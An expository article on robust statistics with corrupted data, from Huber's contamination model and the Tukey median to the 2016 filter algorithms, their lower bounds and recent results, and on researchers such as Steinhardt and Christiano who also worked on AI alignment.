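# High-dimensional robust statistics since 2016 and the researchers it shared with AI safety

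## The problem of estimating from partly corrupted data

Robust statistics is the study of how to make estimates from data that are partly wrong. Statisticians founded the field in the 1960s. They soon had methods that worked well for a single measured quantity, but no method that was both accurate and fast enough to run on records with hundreds of measurements each. Two groups of theoretical computer scientists found the first such methods in 2016, and a large literature followed. A few people in or near that literature, above all Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, also worried about risks from advanced AI and wrote about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. They took a similar approach to both subjects, supposing that an opponent arranges whatever can go wrong and asking what would still hold.

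Robust methods are needed even in one dimension. Suppose a clinic records the weights of a hundred adults, all close to 70 kilograms, and a clerk enters one of them in grams. The mean jumps to about 769, while the median, the middle value when the weights are sorted, stays near 70. A larger error would move the mean further, without limit, but would not affect the median any more, because the median depends only on how many values lie on each side of it. Statisticians measure this difference by the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can drive an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. It is 1/n for the mean of n values, since one bad value is enough, and about one half for the median.

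### The contamination model

An estimator's accuracy depends on what kind of corruption the data can contain. Inliers are the points that come from the distribution of interest, outliers are all other points, and the contamination fraction ε is the share of points that an adversary may add or replace. The outliers can take any values. A bound that holds against every such adversary also holds when the outliers come from a broken sensor, because the sensor can do no more harm than an adversary who controls the same number of points.

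In the model Peter Huber introduced in 1964, the adversary only adds points, without seeing the inliers. The data then follow the mixture (1 − ε)P + εN, where P is the distribution of interest and N is any distribution the adversary chooses. In *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) consider a stronger adversary, who inspects all n points drawn from P, removes up to εn of them and puts arbitrary points in their place. Kamath (2024) points out in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* that this model also covers the case where nobody tampered with the data but the statistician assumed a slightly wrong distribution.

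When the inliers come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and ε is 0.1, Huber's adversary can move the median by at most about 0.14, by putting every outlier far out on one side. The stronger adversary can move it by about 0.25, by shifting the lowest tenth of the points to the top. Both errors are small multiples of ε.

No estimator can do much better than that, however much data it gets. Diakonikolas and Kane explain why with two normal distributions whose means lie about ε apart. An adversary can design a noise distribution for each so that the two contaminated mixtures are identical, and then it is impossible to tell, even from infinitely many samples, which mean is the true one. In ordinary statistics the error shrinks to zero as data accumulate, but under contamination it cannot shrink below a level that depends on ε.

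Every theorem in the field also assumes something about the inliers, for example that they are normally distributed or that their variance has a known upper bound. Diakonikolas and Kane show why with a family of distributions in which exactly one value has positive probability, ε, and that value is the mean. With clean data, the mean is easy to find because it is the only value that repeats. But an adversary who can replace an ε fraction of the points can delete every copy of that value, leaving nothing in the data that identifies the mean.

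### From Tukey to Donoho and Gasko

The field began with a disagreement about how to measure spread. In 1914 the astronomer Arthur Eddington recommended the average absolute deviation. Ronald Fisher, who built much of classical statistics, objected that the root-mean-square deviation is 12% more efficient when errors are normal. In 1960 John Tukey compared the two measures on errors that are almost normal, with a share ε drawn from a normal curve three times as wide. Huber (2009), in *On the Non-Optimality of Optimal Procedures*, reports that Eddington's measure is more efficient for every ε between 0.002 and 0.5, so two wide errors in a thousand are enough to cancel Fisher's advantage. Huber puts the usual rate of gross errors in real data at 1 to 10%. An analyst would not notice low levels of contamination by looking at the data. According to Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions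 to Robust Statistics*, Tukey's main point was that deviations too slight to detect can still do large damage.

Huber turned the observation into a theory in 1964, with *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (reprinted in 1992). He set up a game in which nature picks the error distribution F from an ε-neighbourhood of the normal to maximise the estimator's large-sample variance V, and the statistician picks the estimator to minimise it. *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators* (2015) gives the smallest worst-case V as 1/I(F\*), where I is the Fisher information, a measure of how much each observation reveals about the centre, and F\* is the distribution in the neighbourhood with the least Fisher information. The winning estimate T solves Σ ψ(xᵢ − T) = 0, where ψ leaves residuals between −k and k unchanged and caps larger ones at ±k. The estimate is the mean when k is very large and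 approaches the median as k shrinks toward zero.

In his 1964 paper, Huber analyzed the worst case, but only among symmetric forms of contamination, because asymmetric outliers produce a bias that does not shrink as the sample grows and would soon exceed the variance he was trying to control. He dropped the assumption of symmetry in a finite-sample theory of 1968, and in the 2009 essay he called it "repugnant". The later computer scientists are mostly concerned with the bias that the 1964 paper set aside.

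Also in 1968, Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in a doctoral thesis, and statisticians began to ask how high it could be for data with many coordinates. In *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness*, Donoho and Gasko (1992) found that various methods that reject apparent outliers and average the rest break down at a contamination fraction of 1/(d + 1) or less in d dimensions, which is under 1% for a hundred coordinates. They also studied a generalisation of the median that has a breakdown point of at least 1/(d + 1) and can reach one third if the inliers are symmetric.

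Huber, who had brought the minimax game into robust statistics, distrusted the pursuit of high breakdown points. Least median of squares, a well-known regression method, tolerates nearly half the data being bad, but its error shrinks like n^(−1/3) instead of the usual n^(−1/2), and its computing time grows exponentially with the number of parameters. In the essay on Tukey, Huber called uncritical insistence on a breakdown point near 50% "just as foolish" as uncritical use of one below 5%. Resistance to worst-case reasoning therefore existed within robust statistics long before AI safety was a subject.

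### Why high dimensions defeated the classical estimators

A breakdown point only measures how much bad data it takes to make an estimator's error unbounded. An estimator can have a high breakdown point and still be useless, as the coordinate-wise median shows. This estimator takes the median of each coordinate separately, so it tolerates nearly half the data being bad, just as each median does. But if an adversary places all the outliers far out in the direction (1, 1, …, 1), every coordinate shifts by an amount proportional to ε, and by Pythagoras the total error is about ε√d. Moitra, in *Robust Statistics, Revisited*, gives the example of gene-expression data with ten thousand genes. In that many dimensions, with ε at 0.1, a shift of 0.14 per coordinate produces a total error of 14. Two normal distributions with unit variance and centres that far apart hardly overlap.

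The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, fails for a different reason. Each data point in effect pulls on the estimate with the same force, however far away it is. If the outliers all lie in one direction, their pulls add up to εn. The inliers lie in all directions at a distance of roughly √d, and their pulls cancel at the true mean. When the estimate moves a distance δ from the true mean, the direction to each inlier changes only slightly, so the inliers together pull back with a force of only about nδ/√d. The two forces balance when δ is about ε√d.

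Diakonikolas, Kamath, Kane and colleagues (2021) explain in *Robustness Meets Algorithms* why discarding the points that look wrong gains so little in high dimensions. Nearly all the points of a standard normal sample in d dimensions lie in a thin shell at distance √d from the mean. An adversary can put the outliers in the same shell, all on one side. Checking points one at a time won't find these outliers, because each is as far from the mean as an uncorrupted point, but together they shift the sample mean by about ε√d, where ε is the fraction of corrupted points. Any method that works therefore has to examine the dataset as a whole.

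The Tukey median does that. The depth of a point is the smallest share of the data on either side of a hyperplane through it, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. In one dimension it is the ordinary median. Kamath quotes a theorem that, with normal inliers and n samples in d dimensions, the estimator's error is at most a constant times (√(d/n) + ε). The first term is unavoidable even on clean data, and the second does not depend on d, so the Tukey median solves the statistical problem.

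That point is hard to compute. Depth depends on infinitely many directions, and finding the Tukey median is NP-hard, so a method that ran in polynomial time on every dataset would also give fast solutions to a huge class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. One can approximate the median by taking medians along a fine enough grid of directions and combining them through a linear program, but the number of directions needed grows exponentially with the dimension d. Diakonikolas and colleagues knew of no dataset of even moderate size, with more than six dimensions, on which anyone had computed the Tukey median or its counterpart for covariance. Huber had complained in 1997, in a passage that Kamath reprints, that a practical method ought to handle "a 2000 by 50 matrix or so" and that the recent proposals seemed unable to.

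The estimators available before 2016 compare as follows, for N samples in d dimensions. The tournament tests many candidate answers against each other and keeps the winner. Pruning removes distant points.

| Estimator | Error caused by contamination | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | unlimited | fast |
| Coordinate-wise median | about ε√d | fast |
| Geometric median | about ε√d | polynomial in d and N |
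| Pruning, then the mean | about ε√d | fast |
| Tournament | about ε | N to a power proportional to d |
| Tukey median | about ε | NP-hard |

An error of ε√d is tolerable only when ε, the fraction of corrupted records, is well below 1/√d. With ten thousand coordinates, ε must be well below 1%.

In 2021 the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* published a shorter version of one of the 2016 papers, with a commentary by Steinhardt. He traced the work back to Tukey and credited Donoho, alone and with Gasko, with estimators whose ideas are still useful. He thought the computational question was new, since earlier statisticians had mostly not studied it. Every earlier robust estimator for the mean of a high-dimensional normal distribution had either a large error or no polynomial-time algorithm. He singled out the filter, which repeatedly removes suspicious points until the data pass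 a check, as the technique that later authors used most. He also noted that computer scientists had begun to contribute new statistics, such as protection against new kinds of corruption and estimators that need weaker assumptions. He argued for the work only on algorithmic and statistical grounds and did not mention risks from AI.

### Worst-case guarantees and average-case evaluation

A worst-case guarantee, such as the theorem about the Tukey median, is a bound that holds whatever the adversary does within stated limits. Average-case evaluation judges a method by its mean performance on data from a fixed distribution. In machine learning, this is usually done with a benchmark, a set of test questions that produces a single score. Steinhardt has worked this way too. Imbue's podcast page *Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley* introduces him as a researcher on reliable and aligned systems and describes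 his most recent paper at the time as a test of language models' accuracy in subjects from mathematics to law.

The adversarial model was familiar to theoretical computer scientists. They normally measure an algorithm by its running time on the hardest input, and NP-hardness is a claim about the hardest inputs. Their theory of learning had also included adversaries for decades. Diakonikolas and Kane relate the strong contamination model to "nasty noise", where an opponent corrupts a share of both the examples and their labels. Nasty noise was a stronger version of an older model called malicious noise. Worst-case guarantees are also practical, because a theorist who has one for the mean can use it in the next proof, for regression or for gradient descent, without asking what the data look like at that stage. A good average score on a benchmark does not carry over so easily, because the next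 step may produce data unlike the benchmark's.

Users of a speech recogniser or a translation system mostly supply ordinary inputs, so the system's mean score on a sample of such inputs predicts fairly well how it will perform for them. Mean scores also let two laboratories compare methods that neither can analyse mathematically, which is nearly always the situation with large neural networks. The median protects against corrupted data, but on clean normal data it needs about 57% more observations than the mean for the same precision. An analyst who is sure the data are clean therefore has a good reason to use the mean.

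Each field, though, has held some of both attitudes. Tukey himself favored trials. In 1970 and 1971 a group at Princeton that included Tukey, Huber and Hampel simulated some 68 estimators under about 40 combinations of error distribution and sample size, much like a modern benchmark. The contamination model also combines the two attitudes, since chance produces the inliers and an adversary chooses the outliers. The survey by Diakonikolas and Kane grew out of a chapter for *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms*. By the standards of their own field, the 2016 algorithms relaxed the worst case, because the adversary could change only a fraction of the input.

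Some researchers worked on both robust statistics and AI safety, and one could easily claim that their colleagues welcomed worst-case reasoning about contaminated data but resisted it about advanced AI. This claim needs to be tested before it is explained, because only a handful of researchers worked on both subjects, the welcome came mostly from theorists, and the evidence of resistance is uneven. Seven cases bear on it. Four come from robust learning: the 2016 algorithms, crowdsourcing with dishonest raters, learning when most of the data is untrusted, and data poisoning in practice, where an attacker plants examples in a model's training data. Three come from AI safety: attempts by some of the same people to interest machine learning researchers in AI risk, the worst-case method of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and theorems about detecting backdoors, which are hidden changes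 that make a model misbehave only on inputs containing a trigger.

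## The 2016 algorithms for robust estimation in high dimensions

In April 2016 two groups independently posted papers giving robust estimators for high-dimensional data that run in polynomial time and whose errors depend on the dimension only slightly or not at all. Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech wrote one paper, and Ilias Diakonikolas, Gautam Kamath, Daniel Kane, Jerry Li, Ankur Moitra and Alistair Stewart wrote the other. Both papers use the fact that a small group of outliers cannot move the mean far in any direction without also raising the variance in that direction.

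### What the two papers assume and prove

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019), the full version of the six authors' paper, mostly assumes that the inliers are normally distributed. It allows the stronger adversary, who inspects all the points before replacing a share ε of them. In the simplest case the inliers have identity covariance, so the coordinates are independent and each has variance 1. With on the order of d/ε² samples, where d is the dimension, the method then estimates the true mean to within a constant multiple of ε√log(1/ε), an error bound that does not depend on d.

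When the covariance is also unknown, the method needs about d²/ε² samples (the first analysis required d³/ε²). Clean data would require as many, because a covariance matrix has about d²/2 separate entries. The algorithm returns a complete normal distribution. Its total variation distance from the true one, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two assign to any event, is of order ε log^(3/2)(1/ε). The same paper also handles records made of independent yes-or-no answers, and mixtures of simple distributions, with larger errors. For a mixture of two yes-or-no distributions, the error is of order ε^(1/6), which is about 0.46 at ε = 0.01, where the maximum possible distance is 1.

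Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, allow a wider range of inliers but assume a weaker adversary. Each point is genuine with probability 1 − ε and arbitrary otherwise, so the adversary cannot choose which inliers to delete. The inliers need not be normal, but they must have bounded fourth moments, which limits how often a value can lie far from the mean. The tradeoff is a larger error, with an extra factor of √log d and, for inliers that are not normal, ε^(3/4) in place of ε.

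That power of ε is unavoidable, as a small example in their paper shows. A distribution that takes the values −1 and 1 with equal probability has mean 0. Replacing a share ε of it with points at ε^(−1/4) produces a distribution that also has bounded fourth moments, but its mean is ε^(3/4). Someone who receives data from this mixture cannot tell whether the data are clean with mean ε^(3/4) or contaminated with true mean 0.

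| | Diakonikolas and colleagues | Lai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | inspects the points, then replaces a share ε | controls each point with probability ε |
| Inliers | normal, and a few other named families | any distribution with bounded fourth moments |
| Error of the mean, identity covariance | ε√log(1/ε) | ε√log d if normal, otherwise ε^(3/4)√log d |
| Samples for that error | d/ε² | d/ε² times about log² d |
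| Error of the mean, normal with unknown covariance and largest variance 1 | ε, up to factors of log(1/ε) | √(ε log d) |

### Why outliers that move the mean also raise the variance

Along any direction v, each point has a coordinate measured from the true mean. If a fraction ε of the points are outliers with an average coordinate of a, they move the overall mean along v by εa. Moving it by δ therefore requires a = δ/ε. With ε at 0.1, the outliers must lie on average ten times as far out as the shift they cause. Variance depends on squared distance, and an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the outliers add about ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance along v, or more if they are spread out.

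The survey by Diakonikolas and Kane contains the exact formula for the variance along v. If a is the distance along v between the average inlier and the average outlier, this variance is (1 − ε) times the inliers' variance, plus ε times the outliers' variance, plus ε(1 − ε)a².

If d = 10,000, ε = 0.1 and the inliers are normal with variance 1 in every direction, an adversary can put all the outliers at one point 100 away from the true mean. Nearly all the inliers are between 98 and 102 away from the true mean, because √10,000 is 100, so the outliers' distance is ordinary. The outliers move the sample mean by 10. They are then 90 away from the sample mean, while the inliers are about 100.5 away, so discarding the most distant points would remove inliers first. But the variance along the line from the true mean to the outliers rises from 1 to 0.9 + 0.09 × 100², or about 901.

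An adversary who places the outliers closer in moves the mean less. If they lie only 3 units out along v, the mean moves by 0.3 and the variance is 1.71. At 1 unit, the variance is 0.99, too close to 1 to stand out, but the mean moves by only 0.1. Outliers scattered in random directions hardly matter, because their effects on the mean cancel. An algorithm therefore only needs to find groups of outliers that shift the mean in the same direction, not every outlier.

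A fast method exists for finding the direction of greatest variance, but not for finding the direction that determines a point's Tukey depth. The variance along a unit vector v is vᵀΣv, where Σ is the d × d covariance matrix. The direction that maximises this variance is the top eigenvector of Σ, and the maximum is the top eigenvalue. Standard software computes both. If the top eigenvalue is close to 1, the sample mean has not shifted far in any direction and is safe to use.

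The adversary may also delete inliers. Deleting the highest tenth of a normal sample along v lowers the mean of the rest by about 0.2 and reduces their variance. The proofs therefore require the clean sample to be stable, meaning that after any share ε of it is deleted, the remaining points have a mean within some δ of the true mean and a variance within δ²/ε of 1 in every direction. Normal samples of size d/ε² meet this condition with high probability for δ of order ε√log(1/ε). The logarithm appears because the most extreme share ε of normal values lies about √(2 log(1/ε)) from the centre. If a stable sample is contaminated and its covariance matrix then has top eigenvalue 1 + λ, the error of its mean is at most a constant times δ + √(ελ).

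### The filter, step by step

The filter turns this test into an algorithm. For normal inliers with identity covariance it works as follows.

1. Discard any point that lies much farther than √d from more than a share 2ε of the other points. This step removes only gross outliers.
2. Compute the mean and covariance of the remaining points, then the direction v in which the variance differs most from 1, and the size λ of the difference.
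3. If λ is below a constant times ε log(1/ε), stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure each point's distance from the mean along v. Find a threshold T such that the share of points farther out than T + 3√(ελ) exceeds 8 exp(−T²/2) plus a small correction.
5. Delete the points beyond that distance and go back to step 2.

The term 3√(ελ) in step 4 allows for the outliers having shifted the mean from which the algorithm measures deviations. A suitable threshold always exists, because if deviations along v never exceeded the frequency the formula permits, their squares would add up to an excess variance of at most order ε log(1/ε), and the algorithm would have stopped at step 3.

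The threshold guarantees that the filter removes more outliers than inliers. Because the inliers are normally distributed, at most a fraction 2 exp(−T²/2) of them, again plus a small correction, can lie beyond it. Step 4 deletes points only when about four times as many lie there, so at most about a quarter of the deleted points can be inliers. The filter will usually delete some inliers, but over the whole run it cannot delete more of them than there were outliers at the start. Every round brings the dataset closer to the clean sample, and the proof bounds the number of rounds by d times some logarithmic factors.

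When the algorithm stops, the excess variance is at most of order ε log(1/ε). Substituting this for λ in √(ελ) gives the final error, ε√log(1/ε). A stricter stopping rule would not work, because an adversary can delete extreme inliers, which lowers the variance by about ε log(1/ε), and then add outliers that bring it back to 1.

In the worked example with a million samples, the filter needs one round. Along v, the inliers lie within about 5 units of the true mean, the sample mean is at 10 and the outliers are at 100. The inliers are therefore within about 15 units of the sample mean, and the outliers are 90 units from it. The allowance for the displaced mean is 3√(0.1 × 900), or about 28, so any threshold between that and 90 removes all the outliers and no inliers. The mean of the remaining 900,000 points is about 0.1 from the true mean, which is the ordinary sampling error for that many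 clean points in 10,000 dimensions.

Each round is fast because, according to *Robustness Meets Algorithms*, it needs only a rough approximation to the top eigenvector, which a computer can find in time nearly proportional to the size of the dataset. Klivans, Long and Servedio had already removed outliers along high-variance directions in 2009 to learn a linear classifier from corrupted examples, but their error grew with the logarithm of the dimension.

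### The convex program and the recursive projection

The six authors' second algorithm keeps all the points and assigns weights to them. No weight may exceed 1/((1 − 2ε)n), which prevents the weights from concentrating on a few points. The weighted covariance around the true mean must also be close to the identity. Any weights that meet both conditions give a weighted mean with an error of order ε√log(1/ε).

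The permitted weights form a convex set, so the average of two permitted weightings is also permitted. The classical ellipsoid method can find a point in such a set if it has a subroutine that takes weights outside the set and returns a flat boundary separating them from the target. The set's definition contains the true mean, which is unknown, so the subroutine uses the current weighted mean instead. If this estimate is off by Δ, measuring from it adds only about Δ² to the inliers' variance, but the outliers that caused the error add about Δ²/ε. Since ε is small, the outliers' contribution is much larger, and the boundary still has the ideal weights on the correct side. The ellipsoid method runs in polynomial time but is slow in practice.

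Lai and colleagues used the covariance matrix differently. Their algorithm first reduces the weight of distant points, so that no outlier counts as lying much farther than √d from the centre. It then splits the space into the d/2 directions with the largest variance and the d/2 with the smallest. It uses the sample mean in the low-variance half and repeats the procedure in the high-variance half until one dimension is left, where it takes the median.

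The mean is accurate in the low-variance half because the outliers can add only a limited amount of variance in total. Each adds at most about d to the sum of squared distances, so together they add at most about εd to the variance summed over all d directions. If any direction in the low-variance half had excess variance much larger than ε, all d/2 directions in the other half would have at least as much, and the total would exceed εd. The excess in the low-variance half is therefore at most of order ε, and by the δ²/ε rule the mean there is off by at most about ε. The procedure halves the space about log₂ d times, which is 13 or 14 times for d = 10,000. The errors from these rounds are at right angles, so by Pythagoras they combine to about ε√log d.

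Both groups reduced estimating a covariance matrix to estimating a mean. If x has mean zero, the average of the matrix xxᵀ is the covariance matrix, so one can treat each xxᵀ as a vector with d² coordinates and estimate the mean of these vectors robustly. This requires knowing how the vectors vary when there are no outliers, which depends on the unknown covariance. For normal data, a formula relates this variation to the covariance, and the six authors used it to detect a corrupted covariance by its effect on fourth powers. They also removed an unknown mean by taking differences between pairs of samples. These differences have mean zero, but the contamination fraction doubles.

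### The experiments of 2017

Lai and colleagues reported that their code took a couple of seconds on a laptop for 5,000 samples in 500 dimensions. The six authors had not yet tested their algorithm. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, which appeared at a machine learning conference in 2017, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) reported that a naive version of the filter removed no outliers at all in many realistic settings, because its thresholds were too conservative. They changed the program to measure deviations along v from the median instead of the mean, and to adjust the threshold by repeated trials until it discarded between half and one and a half times the expected number of outliers.

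They also analyzed the filter more carefully and lowered the number of samples it needs to estimate the mean to about d/ε², which is nearly the minimum even for clean data. The old proof required that very few inliers lie far out at any distance, whereas the new one requires only that fewer than a share ε/T² of them lie beyond a distance T, a condition that a smaller sample can satisfy. They also showed that a filter with a randomly chosen threshold has an error of order σ√ε when the inliers are known only to have variance at most σ² in every direction.

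The tests of mean estimation used simulated data with ε at 0.1, 100 to 400 dimensions and 1,000 times as many samples as dimensions. The errors of the plain mean, pruning, the geometric median and RANSAC, which fits a model to many small random subsets and keeps the best, grew steadily with the dimension. The method of Lai and colleagues did much better, and the filter did best, with an error almost equal to that of the mean of the uncorrupted points. The covariance tests used ε at 0.05 and up to 100 dimensions. In the highest dimensions, the filter's excess error was around 0.0001, compared with 0.1 to 2 for the method of Lai and colleagues.

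The other test used genetic data from about 1,400 Europeans. In 2008 Novembre and colleagues had found that plotting such data along the two directions of greatest variance produces a recognisable map of Europe. Diakonikolas and colleagues added artificial points to a 20-dimensional version of the data until these made up a tenth of the total, and the map disappeared. Pruning did not restore the map, but the filter did. Among the alternatives, only the method of Lai and colleagues produced anything similar.

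The filter also removed some real people's data, mostly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The dataset contained only four people from Turkey, and the authors thought a robust method could reasonably treat them as outliers. This is unavoidable under the contamination model because a small population that differs from the majority looks the same as a small share of bad data. An analyst who cares about minorities in the data would want to inspect what the filter removes.

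These experiments test average cases, although the method was designed for the worst case. The authors saw the same pattern with several noise distributions, but they chose the noise themselves, and no opponent adapted it to the filter. The experiments are good evidence for the practical version, but its threshold is a heuristic found by trial and error, and the theorem concerns the cautious thresholds, which had removed nothing.

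### What no algorithm, or no fast algorithm, can do

Some limits on accuracy hold for any method, however slow. For normal inliers, the error cannot fall below the order of ε. For the wider class of sub-Gaussian inliers, whose extreme values are no more frequent than a normal distribution's, it cannot fall below ε√log(1/ε), because two such distributions can agree except in their tails and still have means that far apart. If the variance is at most σ² and nothing else is known, the limit is σ√ε. The filter achieves the last two limits. Even in one dimension, the trimmed mean, which drops the extremes at both ends, is optimal for sub-Gaussian data but not for normal data, according to *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025).

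For normal inliers, a gap therefore remains between the Tukey median's error of ε and the filter's ε√log(1/ε). The extra factor is small, about 1.5 when ε is 0.1 and 2.6 when ε is 0.001. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016) gives strong evidence that no practical algorithm can remove it. The paper considers statistical-query algorithms, which have no access to individual data points. They can only query the approximate average of any bounded function of the data, with no limit on the number of queries. Most standard techniques in machine learning fit this description, including the known robust estimators and methods based on eigenvectors.

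They prove that any statistical-query algorithm with substantially better accuracy than the filter must take more than polynomial time. The proof uses contaminated data that look exactly normal in every direction except one. In that direction, many of the data's moments (the averages of x, x², x³ and so on) match those of a normal distribution. Simple averages therefore do not reveal the direction, and the algorithm has to search for it. They also give an algorithm with error of the optimal order ε and a running time close to the lower bound.

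This result is proved within the statistical-query model without relying on any unproved conjecture. Applying it to algorithms in general requires assuming that the model covers every useful one, but it is known to miss some. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, can quickly learn certain functions from clean data, although no statistical-query algorithm can learn them efficiently. The bound also requires an adversary who can delete inliers. Against an adversary who only adds points, the six researchers who developed the filter found a polynomial-time algorithm that estimates the mean with error of order ε.

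The same technique shows that contamination can raise the number of samples a fast algorithm needs. To estimate the covariance to within a fixed error in every direction, slow algorithms need a number of samples proportional to d, with or without contamination, while the known fast robust algorithms use about d². If only k coordinates of the mean are nonzero, a slow algorithm needs about k log d samples to estimate it, while the known fast robust ones use about k² log d. In both problems, statistical-query algorithms that run in polynomial time need the squared factor.

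Other hardness claims do rest on conjectures. The NP-hardness of the Tukey median rules out a fast algorithm only if P differs from NP, which nobody has proved. The 2016 algorithms do not contradict this hardness result, because it concerns arbitrary datasets and the algorithms are guaranteed to be accurate only when most of the data come from a well-behaved distribution. On such data, any accurate estimate must lie close to the Tukey median. In 2019, Hopkins and Li published a hardness result on improving the error for inliers with bounded higher moments but an unknown covariance. It assumes the small-set expansion hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of finding poorly connected groups in large networks.

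None of these claims uses the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time. Many hardness results in other areas did, and they lost that support in October 2026, when OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

### Advances in 2025 and 2026

The original filter requires its user to state in advance how heavy the inliers' tails are, which affects the achievable error. If the p-th moments are bounded, the error is of order ε^(1−1/p). For ε = 0.1, that is 0.32 when p is 2, 0.18 when p is 4, and close to 0.1 when p is large. Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, show that simple reweighting methods reach the best of these rates without being given p or the bound. These methods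 start with equal weights, compute one top eigenvector per step and reduce the weights of the points that stand out along it.

The result holds when the covariance is known, or when the variance is the same in all directions. For a general unknown covariance, the error still contains a term of order √ε, and the statistical-query bounds suggest that any efficient algorithm would need on the order of d² samples to remove it. The contamination fraction must also stay below one third. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt had earlier found that above this threshold a reweighting method can stop at a solution arbitrarily far from the best one, and the new paper's simulations show the same threshold.

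No method that returns a single answer can work when ε exceeds one half, because two different means can then produce identical data. Most papers assume ε is below one half by a fixed amount. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) studies what happens as ε approaches one half.

Progress on regression, which predicts one quantity from d others, has mostly concerned the number of samples needed. With normal predictors of unknown covariance, an exponential-time method needs about d/ε² samples for an error of order ε times the noise level. A polynomial-time method from 2019 comes within a factor of log(1/ε) of that error but needs about d²/ε² samples. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) presents a fast algorithm that works with fewer than d² samples. Its running time is nearly proportional to the size of the data when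 the predictors have similar variance in all directions. No one yet knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can match the exponential-time method in both error and sample size.

### Reception among theorists and statisticians

Theorists accepted the work at once. The Symposium on Foundations of Computer Science, one of the field's two main conferences, published both papers in 2016, one after the other in its proceedings. The *SIAM Journal on Computing* published the full version of the six-author paper in 2019. An invited book chapter and the research highlight in *Communications of the ACM* followed, and in 2023 Diakonikolas and Kane published a textbook, *Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*.

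Other researchers built on the papers within months. By 2019 the literature included robust methods for graphical models, sparse data, regression, classification, and data that arrive in batches from sources, some of them dishonest. Steinhardt, with Moses Charikar and Gregory Valiant, extended the approach to datasets where most points are bad. More recently, *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) uses robust mean estimation to detect when a data stream changes its behaviour, and *RobustLDS* (2026) applies the strong contamination model to systems that evolve over time.

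Statisticians also took up the subject, accepting the adversarial model as a starting point but asking for stronger theorems. Oliveira and colleagues, who call the 2016 papers seminal, point out that most of the later algorithms guarantee their accuracy only with a constant probability, such as 9 in 10. Statisticians who study heavy-tailed data expect the chance of failure to shrink exponentially as the sample grows. These statisticians also prefer error bounds that replace the dimension d with a measure of how many directions carry substantial variance, which can be far smaller than d.

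The papers made that model easy to accept because they justified it without assuming an actual attacker. Both begin with the observation that real data never follow a statistical model exactly. The 2017 paper gives the example of merging two medical studies when one group of patients does not fit the model. It also quotes Huber's 1997 complaint about impractical methods and presents the filter as an answer to it. A statistician could welcome the algorithms as a way to handle messy data, without any view on malicious opponents or the risks of advanced AI.

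## Crowdsourcing with dishonest raters, and where safety concerns entered

Jacob Steinhardt came to the same mathematics out of concern about AI. In a 2021 interview with Imbue, he recalled choosing machine learning for graduate school in 2011 because he expected AI to have a huge effect on the world within 50 or 100 years. He had read arguments that AI could be very risky and others that it could be one of the best technologies ever, and he wasn't sure what to think.

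### From human feedback to corrupted data

Steinhardt first tried to formally specify what an AI system should do. He made little progress, because formalizing even the plain-English description of a software function takes an enormous amount of work. So he asked what makes ordinary software dependable, and where machine learning falls short of that. For one thing, a trained model is reliable only on inputs that resemble its training data, and nobody can tell from a single input whether that condition holds.

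The other shortcoming concerned human values. A system trained on examples of what people want may still go wrong in unfamiliar situations. Its knowledge of the world may fail there too, but it can keep correcting that knowledge with new observations. People may not be able to give it enough feedback about their values, especially if it is smarter than they are or acts very fast.

Learning what people want therefore requires a lot of data from them, and some of it will be wrong. Steinhardt's original idea was an error-correcting code for crowdsourced feedback. Such a code adds redundancy to a message, for instance by sending every symbol three times, so that the receiver can reconstruct it even if some symbols are garbled. With human feedback, the redundancy would come from asking many people the same questions. He and his collaborators then realised that their mathematics covered any corrupted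 training data, whether or not it came from people.

This is a recollection from about five years later, and the papers give other reasons, but it matches the order in which they appeared. The first paper was about crowdsourcing. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016), the more general paper that followed, describes the crowdsourcing paper as an early version of the same work.

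### Christiano's reputation system

Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, had already studied how to learn from people when many of them are dishonest. In *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2014), he asks whether members of a huge online community can trust one another as villagers do, even though they rarely meet twice and many may be manipulators.

His main example is a game of favours. Each round randomly pairs two users, say Alice and Bob. Alice may do Bob a favour that lowers her utility by 1 and raises his by slightly more than 1 on average, so everyone would gain if everyone did favours. But Bob's actual benefit is either 0 or some larger amount ρ. If Bob reports no benefit, other users cannot tell whether Alice was unlucky, Alice never did the favour, or Bob is lying.

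Suppose a fraction α of the N users are honest, meaning they follow Christiano's protocol. Let g be the average net gain from a favour. If the honest users knew each other, they could do favours only among themselves, and after kN rounds each would have gained αgk on average. Christiano's protocol achieves at least αgk minus a constant times ρk^(2/3)/α, without anyone knowing who is honest. This holds however many dishonest users there are and whatever they do.

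The loss grows more slowly than the gain, so honest users eventually gain more than they lose. But if a third of the users are honest, g is 0.5 and ρ is 2, the guaranteed net gain becomes positive only after about 47,000 rounds per user, even if the unknown constant is 1.

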